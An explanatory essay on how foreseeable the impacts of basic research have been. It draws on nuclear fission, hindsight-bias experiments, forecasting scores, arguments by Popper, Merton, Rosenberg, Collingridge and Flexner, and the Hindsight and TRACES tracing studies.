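# How foreseeable were the downstream impacts of past foundational research?

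## What it means to foresee the impact of research

Basic science has repeatedly led to technology that changed how people live, work and fight, but how much warning people had has varied widely. The chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. By 25 January 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard was talking about atomic bombs to a New York banker (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). By contrast, number theory, the study of whole numbers, was for most of the twentieth century a common example of mathematics with no practical use. Then in 1978 Rivest, Shamir and Adleman used theorems about prime numbers, some more than two centuries old, to let people exchange secret messages without first sending each other a key (*A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*).

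Both are cases of foundational research, which produces general knowledge or methods that people later use to build many applications, whether or not the researchers had a use in mind. Downstream impact is what happens once others take up a result. Someone finds an application (a cipher made from primes), someone turns it into a product (software that encrypts a payment), people adopt the product, and society responds. For example, shops move online, criminals adapt, and governments argue over who may read encrypted data. The lag is the time between the result and whichever of these steps is being discussed.

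Each step depends on decisions by people who had no part in the research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, provided the step before it has happened. The whole path then has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. But a single result may start dozens of paths, so a forecast that it will matter for something can be much more likely to be right than a forecast of how it will matter. The vaguer forecast is also much less useful, because nobody can prepare for an unspecified impact.

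### Five things a person might foresee

"Was the impact foreseeable?" is really several questions, because a person looking ahead from a result might foresee any of five things:

- Feasibility, or whether it can be done. In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on a neutron chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction sets off more.
- Use, or what it is for. The letter that Einstein (1939), in *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, addressed to President Roosevelt named uranium as a possible new source of energy, and went on to describe a bomb.
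- Timing, or when. A forecast of 1964 had reliable weather forecasts coming into use between 1972 and 1988.
- Scale, or how large and how costly. A forecast of 1967 had installed power in the European Economic Community growing from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000.
- Social effect, or what people and institutions then do. A physicist in 1939 might have foreseen that the profession would come to depend on government money.

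The forecasts of 1964 and 1967, which come from a review of long-range forecasting by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, differ in how easily anyone can check them. Checking the forecast about megawatts only requires looking up a figure, while checking the weather forecast depends on what counts as "reliable". One success proves a claim about feasibility right, but failure to date never quite proves it wrong, since success may still come. Claims about social effects often have no agreed test.

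A forecaster can also be right about one of the five and wrong about another. Many physicists in 1939 accepted that a bomb was conceivable but, as Badash and colleagues describe, supposed that the next generation would build it. Anyone who reports that physicists "foresaw the bomb" therefore has to specify what they foresaw, such as its possibility or its timing.

### Who foresaw it, and what that proves

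It also matters how widely people held the expectation. One person may have foreseen an outcome, the field as a whole may have expected it, or someone may have acted on it, and these degrees of foresight differ in practical value. A lone forecaster who turns out to be right is of little help to an official who cannot tell that forecaster from unreliable ones. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts two people who had the idea of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before news of fission spread, and three more who reached it independently within about a week afterwards. A government that polled the leading physicists before the news would not have found the idea.

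Actions are better evidence of foresight than statements, because acting requires some sacrifice. Szilard, for example, took out his chain-reaction patent in secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied what his case could teach about other disruptive technologies, and its *New report* (2015) gives the conclusions. But actions are an imperfect measure of belief. A person may act on a 5% chance if the harm would be great enough, and people who foresee an impact may fail to act for mundane reasons. In 1939 the technical adviser of the US Naval Research Laboratory was interested in uranium but found that regulations forbade a contract. Secrecy can also hide evidence of foresight. Szilard assigned his patent to the British Admiralty so that nobody would publish it, and a historian who searched only the journals of the time would miss it. The public record probably understates foresight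 most where the forecaster thought the research was dangerous.

Treating an impact as foreseen because somebody predicted it overstates foresight, often badly. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, but novelists have imagined a great many other things. If 200 commentators with no special insight each make one bold prediction with a 2% chance of coming true, four will be right on average. If the predictions are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. So a later reader could almost certainly find a prescient quotation even if nobody had any special insight. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, whom Open Philanthropy quotes, call such predictions "odd lucky hits".

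A prediction is better evidence of foresight when it is specific, when it gives a mechanism that turned out to be right, or when the same person made other predictions that a reader can check. Without such support it is weak evidence, because it is easy to find old forecasts that look prescient and others that look silly. Open Philanthropy found that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, with supporters listing the prescient ones and skeptics the silly ones.

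### Hindsight, and the research that went nowhere

Anyone who judges old research today already knows how it turned out, and so is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once one knows it. In the classic experiment, reported in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that broke out between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group was told nothing more. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four were given false information. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, based on the passage.

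In Fischhoff's study, students who did not know the outcome of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who did not know the outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events, and in all of them students gave an outcome a higher probability when they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

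That result alone does not prove a mistake, because someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about such wars and may reasonably revise the odds. Fischhoff therefore told a new group of students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. The gap barely shrank, to 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked others to guess the answers of students who did not know the outcome. In another study, people estimated how likely various events were on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union before he made them. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had occurred.

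The outcome students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one class, students who had read of a British victory rated this detail 5.78 on a seven-point scale of relevance, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. A historian of technology reading old papers is similarly likely to notice the remarks that point towards what happened and dismiss those that point elsewhere.

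The size of the effect is still unsettled. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the version in which people try to set the outcome aside, with 890 participants, and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. They also repeated a later experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff that is closer to the present subject because it tested how people judge scientific findings. The difference there was 0.40, according to *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the first of these tests on 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. Another entry in the atlas, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one more failed replication, but it may not be independent of the Brazilian study, which it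 closely resembles (both added a measure of depressive symptoms).

Still, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that the bias has appeared in many other settings, including patent evaluation and the writing of history. It adds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might. It is therefore better to read what people wrote before they knew the outcome, since nobody can correct for hindsight by resolving to be careful or by subtracting a fixed amount from an estimate.

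Even a fair reader of old documents faces a second problem, selection on success. Suppose 100 lines of research looked about equally promising in their day, and five went on to change the world. A historian studies those five and finds that each had an early enthusiast who predicted it would. If the other 95 had such enthusiasts too, these predictions didn't help identify which lines would succeed. Historians seldom write about the failures, so the evidence needed for this comparison is usually missing.

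### Keeping score

In the imaginary case above, five in 100 lines of research succeeded. That 5% is the base rate, which is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. It is the natural starting point for a forecast about any one case, though it is usually hard to decide which cases count as similar.

To judge forecasters fairly one needs forecasts with numbers attached. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the things to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. The Brier score measures accuracy forecast by forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% that comes true scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If the event fails to happen, the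 same forecast scores (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49. Ten such forecasts of which seven come true average 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. (Some tournaments add up the error on both possible answers, which doubles all these figures.)

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but states *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest exactly when *p* = *q*. Exaggerating or hedging therefore worsens the expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

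A good score can nevertheless reflect little insight. Someone who gave each of the 100 lines of research a 5% chance would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks much better than 0.21, but would have no idea which five would succeed. A forecaster who gave 60% to the right five and 2% to the rest would score about 0.008, and only the difference between these two scores reflects insight into the research. This is why Open Philanthropy insists on a baseline, meaning the score of some simple method on the same questions, and warns against comparing people who forecast different things. Weather forecasters may score better than forecasters of new social movements because weather is easier to predict.

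### What each kind of evidence can establish

We can use theoretical arguments to identify which impacts of research nobody could predict even in principle. But we have to count cases to learn how many of the other impacts people predict in practice.

Studies that trace a technology back to the research behind it can measure the lag between research and use, and show whether the researchers had that use in mind. Because these studies start with technologies that worked, they cannot show how likely a promising result is to lead to a technology. Letters, patents, notebooks and papers from the time are the best evidence of what people thought before the outcome was known, and Badash and colleagues rightly rank them above reminiscences. A clear statement in a dated letter proves that somebody had the idea by then, but establishing what a field expected takes many more documents. The absence of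 such statements proves little where people had reason to keep quiet.

An audit checks every forecast in an old set against what happened, so it counts the misses as well as the hits. Most of the forecasters did not expect anyone to check, and they wrote vaguely and rarely gave probabilities. As a result, an auditor can often count how many forecasts came true without being able to judge how good the forecasters were. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking exact questions and scoring the answers, but they look less far ahead because the organisers have to wait for each question to resolve. They are also a poor test of whether anyone can foresee a use that nobody has yet thought of, because whoever writes the question has already imagined the development.

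Trend extrapolation means projecting a measured past rate of change into the future. It can be used to estimate timing and scale, but only for a quantity that is already being measured. For example, a curve of falling costs can't be used to predict what people will do with a technology once it is cheap.

Programs that predict which papers will matter can process thousands of papers, including forgotten ones, so they largely avoid the bias of studying only successful research. But they usually predict citations, which come early in the path from result to impact. Language models can also benefit from hindsight, because if a model's training text extends past a paper's publication date, that text may already describe the paper's impact. A fair test needs outcomes that occurred after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends.

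AI's founding papers provide the same kind of evidence as the physicists' letters, and are closer in subject to the research that people now want to judge. They share the letters' main weakness, because anyone who lists founding papers today already knows which ones mattered.

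## Arguments that research impacts cannot be predicted, and the replies

Some writers have argued on general grounds that people will fail to foresee what research leads to, however carefully they try. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this followed from logic. Others inferred it from the history of inventions, and science administrators have used it to defend funding research with no particular use in mind.

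### Popper on the growth of knowledge

Popper set out his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the belief that history follows laws from which we can read off the future. A blog post, *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, reprints the passage. The core of it is:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
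2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper was attacking political prophecies such as Marxism, but his argument applies even more directly to predictions of research impact, which are entirely about the effects of new knowledge.

Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge shapes history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the resources and population trends of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about producing food. Popper's argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. He found this claim convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, anyone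 who could write down tomorrow's theorem and its proof would already have the theorem. He also offered a formal argument, for which he credited Alan Turing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, its conclusion is that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results, and Popper held that the same is true of a whole society.

*Popper and the Course of History*, an article in the Mises Institute's Mises Wire, objects that the claim is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later but do not know now, then nobody can know it now, but it does not follow that there will be any. Similarly, students cannot know the answers they don't know, but that doesn't mean they will miss any exam questions. This logic seems right. It does little to help forecasters, though, since the writer still expects unanticipated discoveries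 to influence history, as they have in the past.

A bigger weakness is that the claim only rules out stating the content of a discovery before anyone has made it. People can still predict that somebody will solve a problem. As the Mises Wire article mentions, some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. People can also give a probability, such as a 30% chance of a room-temperature superconductor by 2050, without knowing how to make one. And they can work out what follows from a discovery that has already been made, as Szilard did with fission.

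Popper conceded much of this. He wrote that he had ruled out prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences events, and he allowed forecasts that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. His argument is therefore stronger when more discoveries still lie between the research and its impact. Someone trying in 1839 to foresee the atomic weapons of 1945 would have needed to know about radioactivity, the atomic nucleus and the neutron, none of which had been discovered.

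Popper also objected to long-range forecasts because trends are not laws and may stop when the conditions behind them change. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and Popper thought that society is neither. The post on longtermism uses this distinction against forecasts of superintelligent AI that extrapolate the growth of computing power. It argues that climate projections are different in kind because they rest on physical laws. Max Daniel, the researcher the post responds to, had said that the two kinds of forecast differ only in degree.

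Daniel seems closer to the truth. We can use physics to estimate roughly how much warming a given quantity of carbon dioxide will cause, but the quantity people emit by 2100 depends on the future price of batteries and solar panels, and therefore on future knowledge. Climate scientists therefore make projections for several emissions scenarios, which are conditional predictions of the kind Popper accepted. People can forecast the effects of a research result in the same way, as long as they remember that the probability of the condition is uncertain.

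### Merton on unanticipated consequences

The sociologist Robert Merton asked a more practical question in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936): why do people so often miss the consequences of what they do? He gave five reasons:

- Ignorance. Sometimes the outcome depends on too many circumstances for anyone to work out, and sometimes working it out would take more time than people can spare.
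- Error. People often assume, for example, that what worked before will work again.
- The "imperious immediacy of interest". People can want the immediate result so much that they do not consider the later ones.
- Basic values. People may do what their values require without asking what will follow.
- Self-defeating prediction. A public forecast can change how people behave, so that it fails to come true.

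Merton was writing about action in general, but some items on his list easily apply to researchers. A scientist racing to publish before a rival has an immediate interest. One who believes in pursuing the truth wherever it leads acts on a basic value.

His example of a self-defeating prediction was Marx's forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialist preaching encouraged workers to organise and bargain collectively, which slowed the impoverishment Marx had predicted. McDonough makes a similar point about employers, who could read Marx and change their practices to head off a revolution. Such predictions are hard to score. Suppose computer scientists warn that a new technique will make it easy to forge signatures, banks tighten their checks, and forgery does not rise. A scorer would mark the warning wrong even though it was valuable. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem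 by saying what they expect to happen if nobody reacts.

Merton's list explains failures of foresight without estimating how common they are, and some of the causes have remedies. For instance, a reviewer with no stake in the result can correct for the researcher's immediate interest. Some unintended consequences are also foreseen. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* (2024), gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller, expecting but not intending it to cause drowsiness, and warns the patient not to drive. Some of the harm that people later blamed on a lack of foresight was probably foreseen by somebody, but others went ahead anyway.

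A stronger position is that social effects are unpredictable in principle. In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, Lohse (2024) rejects three arguments for this position, including one from chaos theory. He also discusses a model by the economist Thomas Schelling in which two types of household live on a grid, and each is unhappy only if more than, say, 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. The households still sort themselves into separate neighbourhoods. Nobody can deduce this pattern directly from the rule, but a computer simulation can show it before it appears in a real town. However, the simulation requires knowing the rule people follow. People may not have formed habits around a new technology yet, so a simulation of its effects would rest on guesses about their behaviour.

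### Rosenberg on uncertainty after invention

The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that much of the uncertainty about an invention remains after it has been shown to be feasible, because people have been remarkably bad at anticipating the impact of inventions even then.

One reason is that new technologies are primitive when they first appear. Around 1949 Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market for computers. This opinion was defensible at the time, because the ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, contained 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. Watson did not foresee how much engineers would improve computers. Experts can make the same mistake about whether a technology is feasible. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine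 for aircraft was impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over one pound for existing engines. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

An invention's usefulness may also depend on other inventions. The laser was no use to telephone companies until they had optical fibre, and electricity needed new motors and new factories. The dynamo came into use in the early 1880s, but only 25% of American factories used electric power in 1910, and 75% in 1930. According to Rosenberg, productivity gains did not become significant until the 1920s, because owners had to redesign their plants to take advantage of electricity, and many waited for the old buildings to wear out first.

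Some inventions also found uses that their inventors did not have in mind. Engineers developed the steam engine to pump water out of mines. Guglielmo Marconi saw radio as a way to send private messages where wires could not reach, such as between ships, and did not think of broadcasting. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions and now use them for more than 20 conditions, including some unrelated to the heart. As late as 1956, the computer pioneer Howard Aiken said it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to suit a department store's billing.

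Rosenberg concluded that "ignorance" may be the right word for this situation, since decision-makers lack "even marginally informative" probabilities for the possible outcomes. His evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Luc Soete, an economist who commented on the paper, asked whether historians notice certain technologies because their effects were surprising. Rosenberg had admitted that his cases were anecdotal, though he had picked them for their economic importance. Measuring how often people are surprised would require selecting major technologies without regard to surprise, then checking what people had expected of each. Soete also doubted that uncertainty is equally great in every field. Drug research involves a lot of trial and error, while chip designers were following a fairly straightforward path of miniaturisation.

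In some of the same cases, someone did foresee the use. David Sarnoff, who had little education, imagined radio bringing news and music into every household, and later built the business that did it. What the inventor thought may therefore be a poor test of whether a use was foreseeable, because understanding the physics of radio is a different skill from guessing what households will want. But many people with vivid imaginations were wrong. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, also replying to Rosenberg, recalled that people half a century earlier had expected space travel to be common by the 1990s, and that many had feared all-powerful central governments. He thought Rosenberg's paper should have included resistance to new technology as a source of uncertainty. For example, opponents of the French inventor of the sewing machine burned down his workshop.

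Rosenberg nevertheless made a cautious forecast of his own. In 1996, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, he suggested that the great benefits might still lie ahead, by analogy with electricity, which had taken forty years. Soete distrusted such analogies. US productivity growth did speed up in the second half of the 1990s. A single success proves little, but it suggests that past lags can help predict timing even when nobody can list the eventual uses.

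### Collingridge on control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, it is easy to change course, but nobody knows enough about the harm it will do to justify the change. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission that, early in the twentieth century, thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

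Collingridge assumed that social effects are hard to foresee, so his dilemma is not separate evidence that they are. It does give a reason to care about when people foresee them, because the knowledge is much less useful after everyone has adopted the technology.

He recommended choices that people can reverse cheaply and whose mistakes show up quickly, a remedy that did not depend on better forecasts. Others who distrusted prediction gave similar advice. Popper favoured "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government pursues one specific goal at a time so that it can spot side effects and correct them. Rosenberg warned against committing early to any single large project, and wanted governments to spread research money over many alternatives and decide in stages.

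Advocates of anticipatory governance, which David Guston and others developed in the 2000s with nanotechnology in mind, tried to do more at the early stage by working through several plausible futures, consulting the public, and having social scientists work alongside researchers in the laboratory. This is less demanding than prediction. According to Andrews, prediction aims at the single most likely future, while foresight helps people prepare for several. The risk is that what actually happens was not among the futures anyone considered.

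The dilemma is also less severe than it sounds. Some time usually passes between a technology's first use and its general adoption, and the cases Andrews studied suggest that society often tries to catch up during that time. Late control is sometimes possible too. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, for about half a century before governments agreed in 1987 to cut production.

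Research is harder to reverse than a product, however, because a regulator can take a drug off the market but nobody can withdraw a theorem once other people have read it. This hardly matters for most results, since governments can still regulate the products that come later. It matters a great deal if the knowledge itself is dangerous, because the decision to publish may be the last one that anybody can control.

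### Flexner and the case for useless knowledge

Abraham Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, argued in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939) that curiosity, with no thought of use, had driven most of the discoveries that benefited humanity. Marconi got the credit for radio, but Flexner thought his contribution was almost inevitable once James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves and Heinrich Hertz had detected them. Neither Maxwell nor Hertz cared about applications. Since nobody could have picked out such work for its usefulness, Flexner concluded that institutions should give able people freedom and accept some waste. He did not claim that all research eventually becomes useful, or that it needs to.

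Later defenders have told similar stories. The National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) describes Osamu Shimomura, who began studying in the early 1960s why certain jellyfish glow green. Biologists now use the protein that makes them glow to follow individual cells in living tissue, and Shimomura shared a Nobel Prize in 2008. The report also describes a failed tuberculosis drug that made some patients "inappropriately happy", and so became the first antidepressant on the market. Another example is a strengthened glass that Corning shelved in 1971 and revived in 2007 for the iPhone.

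These stories show that research can have uses nobody expected. Since they are all successes, they do not show that undirected research is more useful than directed research. The drug and the glass are not examples of undirected research, since doctors were trying to treat tuberculosis and Corning was trying to make products. The National Research Council also says it is impossible to predict "all of the outcomes" of basic research. That is surely true, but it does not tell us how many of the important outcomes people could predict.

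Technology also influences science. BBVA OpenMind's *Radical Innovations*, a later essay by Rosenberg, recalls that Karl Jansky founded radio astronomy when he picked up radio noise from the stars while investigating static on overseas telephone calls. Bell Labs got the transistor by deliberately looking for a replacement for the vacuum tube, so people had one important use in view from the start, although it was far from the only one. Physicists then flocked to the study of solids, which few of them had worked on before. Two American studies of the 1960s, Hindsight and TRACES, traced particular technologies back to their origins to try to measure how much undirected research contributes.

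Flexner and those who later made his argument also stood to benefit if people accepted it. He ran an institute that depended on private gifts, and the National Research Council used the unpredictability of research to argue that government should support basic science in every major field. If nobody can tell which grants will produce useful results, nobody can blame a funder for the ones that don't. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to expect success stories to circulate more widely than failures. If benefits are unpredictable, harms presumably are too, but defenders of undirected research mention this much less often.

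### Which kinds of foresight are at risk

Even if all five arguments are sound, they threaten different things.

| Argument | What it threatens most | What people might still foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | Feasibility and timing, where a discovery is still missing, and whatever depends on that discovery | The consequences of known results, and what would follow if someone made a given discovery |
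| Merton | Social effect | Feasibility, and effects that do not depend on how people react to the forecast |
| Rosenberg | Use and scale, and timing where other inventions are needed | The intended use, and rough lags based on similar cases |
| Collingridge | Social effect, while it is still cheap to act | Effects that show up in early use |
| Flexner | Use | That a broad field will produce something useful |

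Feasibility is the easiest to predict, at least once the key discovery has been made, though experts can still misjudge it, as the committee on gas turbines did. Social effects are the hardest to predict because they depend on use, scale and how people respond.

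## Studies that traced technologies back to their scientific origins

Flexner and Rosenberg argued from examples they had picked themselves. In the 1960s, some agencies that funded research wanted numbers, and they got them by tracing finished technologies back to the research behind them. For each technology, an investigator lists the research it depended on and finds out when researchers did each piece and what they were trying to achieve. Their aims matter because if a researcher was working towards a use, somebody had foreseen it.

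Research done without a practical aim can still have foreseeable consequences. Hahn had no practical aim when he discovered fission, yet Szilard was talking about bombs within weeks. The share of undirected research in a technology's history is therefore only a rough guide to how much of the outcome came as a surprise.

### Project Hindsight

In the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending, about $10 billion between 1945 and 1963, had led to better weapons. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) presents the results of the department's study of 20 weapon systems, including the Minuteman and Polaris missiles, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite.

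Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers compared each system with the one it replaced, and looked for parts that relied on knowledge the earlier designers had not used. They asked the system's engineers where this knowledge came from, then asked the people those engineers named, and so on until they reached the originator. The teams counted one event each time somebody had a new idea and tested whether it would work. They described 710 events, probably between a third and a half of what a more thorough search would have found.

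The teams classed 91% of the events as technology, such as developing a new material or showing that a device could do a particular job, and 9% as science. Undirected science, meaning work done mainly to extend knowledge, made up about two of the 710 events, or less than a third of 1%. In 61% of the events the researchers were trying to meet the needs of a specific weapon system, and in another 27% they were working on a more general technical problem.

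These figures suggest that nearly all the researchers had some use in mind, but they foresaw only some of the uses. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering believed that over 80% of the events had contributed to at least three applications besides the systems in the study. The teams traced backwards because researchers, particularly those doing more basic work, seldom knew about many of the eventual applications.

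Even engineers who had a specific weapon in mind were poor at foreseeing what research they would need. The department began developing the Lance missile after being assured that the necessary science and technology already existed. The assurances were wrong, since about 41% of the events behind Lance happened after development had started. For Minuteman II the figure was 60%. According to the report, this happens because designers extrapolate from experience and are sometimes too optimistic.

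### The reply from the National Science Foundation

The finding about undirected science was bad news for the agencies that funded such research, which were already losing political support. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) quotes President Lyndon Johnson as saying in 1966 that the time had come "to zero in on the targets".

The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics that early computers used for memory) and matrix isolation, a technique for studying short-lived molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. The investigators went back as far as the 1850s. Their history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends in the early 1950s, when computers became the first commercial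 use for ferrites.

About 70% of the events in TRACES were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of understanding and without special regard for its application. Another 20% were research for a specific application, and 10% were development. Non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The National Science Foundation concluded that all five innovations had originated in non-mission research.

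### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differed most obviously in how far back they looked. Hindsight generally excluded work from before 1945, or before 1935 for science. The designers of Polaris settled its main requirements in 1957, so for most purposes the teams looked back only 12 years. Fewer than 16% of the technology events drew on science from after 1935. The rest came from trial and error, were inventions that needed no scientific explanation, or applied nineteenth-century theory, such as Maxwell's equations, that was too old to count.

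The timing data in TRACES allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. By 20 years before the innovation, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, as had 38% of the events aimed at an application. Suppose there were 100 events, split as above into 70 non-mission, 20 application and 10 development events. A 20-year window would keep 21 of the non-mission events, about 12 of the application events and perhaps all 10 of the development events. The non-mission share would fall from 70% to about half (21 of 43), which is still far more than Hindsight's 9% for all of science, let alone its figure for undirected science.

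Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of technologies. Comparing a weapon with its predecessor excludes the research behind anything they share, such as radio if the old missile already used it, and leaves mostly the work of improving a known kind of machine. TRACES looked at new kinds of product and stopped counting when each one was introduced, so it left out the later engineering that makes a product cheap and reliable. Two of its five innovations, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are also mainly tools for scientists, so one would expect them to come out of scientific research.

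The results also depend on how the studies count events. Both report shares of events, which gives every event the same weight. In Hindsight, the transistor counts as one event, and so does a method of welding aluminium for the howitzer. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering defended this by noting that a transistor would be of little value in a missile's guidance computer if the other components were still large and leaky. That shows the missile needed all of these components, but it doesn't justify weighting them equally. If one scientific discovery makes 20 engineering improvements possible, science accounts for only 1 event in 21, or about 5%, although none of the improvements could have happened without it. In the same report, the Office says it is unlikely that people who knew no wave mechanics could have invented the transistor.

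Classifying an event also takes judgement. TRACES left the classification to a separate team for each innovation, and the teams had to decide what had motivated people who might have died decades earlier. If a physicist at a telephone company studied how electrons move through crystals, one investigator could reasonably classify the research as a search for understanding and another as work on amplifiers.

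Each study's findings suited its sponsor. The Department of Defense could say that it had directly funded 85% of the events and could not rely on anyone else to produce the knowledge it needed. The National Science Foundation could say that innovation begins with the kind of research it funds. A draft of Hindsight's first report, in 1966, concluded that recent undirected research had contributed very little. After the foundation and the White House's science office expressed concern, the department changed the passage to say that research had contributed most when it was "oriented".

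Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit an objective analysis. The criticism of TRACES is fair, but Hindsight could not have settled the question either. Its final report warns that nobody can validly draw conclusions from it about the long-term value of undirected research. According to AIP's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, officials at the time also discounted any direct relevance to basic research in general, although they were considering borrowing its method.

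The two sets of results are compatible if undirected research matters a great deal to the first version of a technology but much less to later ones. In that case, the uses of research should be easier to foresee when the research improves an existing technology.

### Heart and lung medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, who published their study in *Science* in 1976, worried that the government would apply lessons from weapons to medicine. According to Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010), a post on a blog that defends animal research, they asked physicians to name the most important advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous 30 years, and had specialists vote to reduce the list to ten. Then, with the help of consultants, they examined about 4,000 articles and identified those that had been essential to these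 advances.

Comroe and Dripps found that 62% of the key articles reported basic research, and that 41% were not clinically oriented when they appeared. The 41% is more relevant to foresight than the more often quoted 62%, because it concerns what the researchers had in mind. Together, the figures imply that at least 21% of the key articles reported basic research by people who had a medical problem in mind. The true share with no medical aim may have been higher than 41%, since Comroe and Dripps counted an article as clinically oriented even if it mentioned a disease only in passing. Such mentions are hard to interpret, because some scientists who mention a disease have thought about how to treat it, while others are just following the custom of their field.

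In 1987 Richard Smith, later the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, called the study by Comroe and Dripps "unscientific". Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose the physicians, how many specialists they contacted or how they combined the votes. When Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies, they concluded that it was not repeatable, reliable or valid, so they used a more automatic method. They started with recent papers on an advance, kept the most cited 5%, collected the papers that those papers cited, and repeated the selection for each earlier generation. About 17 years back, only 2% to 21% of the research behind five advances was basic.

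This does not refute the figure of 62%. The blog *Speaking of Research* points out that the new method classified each paper by its journal and left about 40% of the papers in an "unknown" category. The journal *Immunology* counted as clinical investigation, although a reader of the blog objected that most of its papers report basic research. Jonathan Grant later told the blog's author that he now thought the measure was too crude. The two attempts to estimate the contribution of basic research to medicine gave answers of 2% and 62%, and neither is reliable enough to plan a budget on.

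### Computing and patents

The best-known tracing for computing is a chart called the "tire tracks" diagram, in the National Research Council's *Evolving the High Performance Computing and Communications Initiative to Support the Nation's Information Infrastructure* (1995). For each field, such as graphics or networking, the chart has separate lines for university research, company research, and products, and marks when the field became a billion-dollar business. Arrows show ideas and people moving in both directions between universities and companies. The council concluded that a major idea takes at least 10 years, and more often 15, to get from the first research to commercial success. It also thought that unexpected results were often the most important, and gave electronic mail as an example.

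The chart is useful for estimating lags but not the odds of success, because it includes only fields that became large businesses. Later editions added fields as they grew, but still don't show how many others looked promising in 1970 and are now forgotten.

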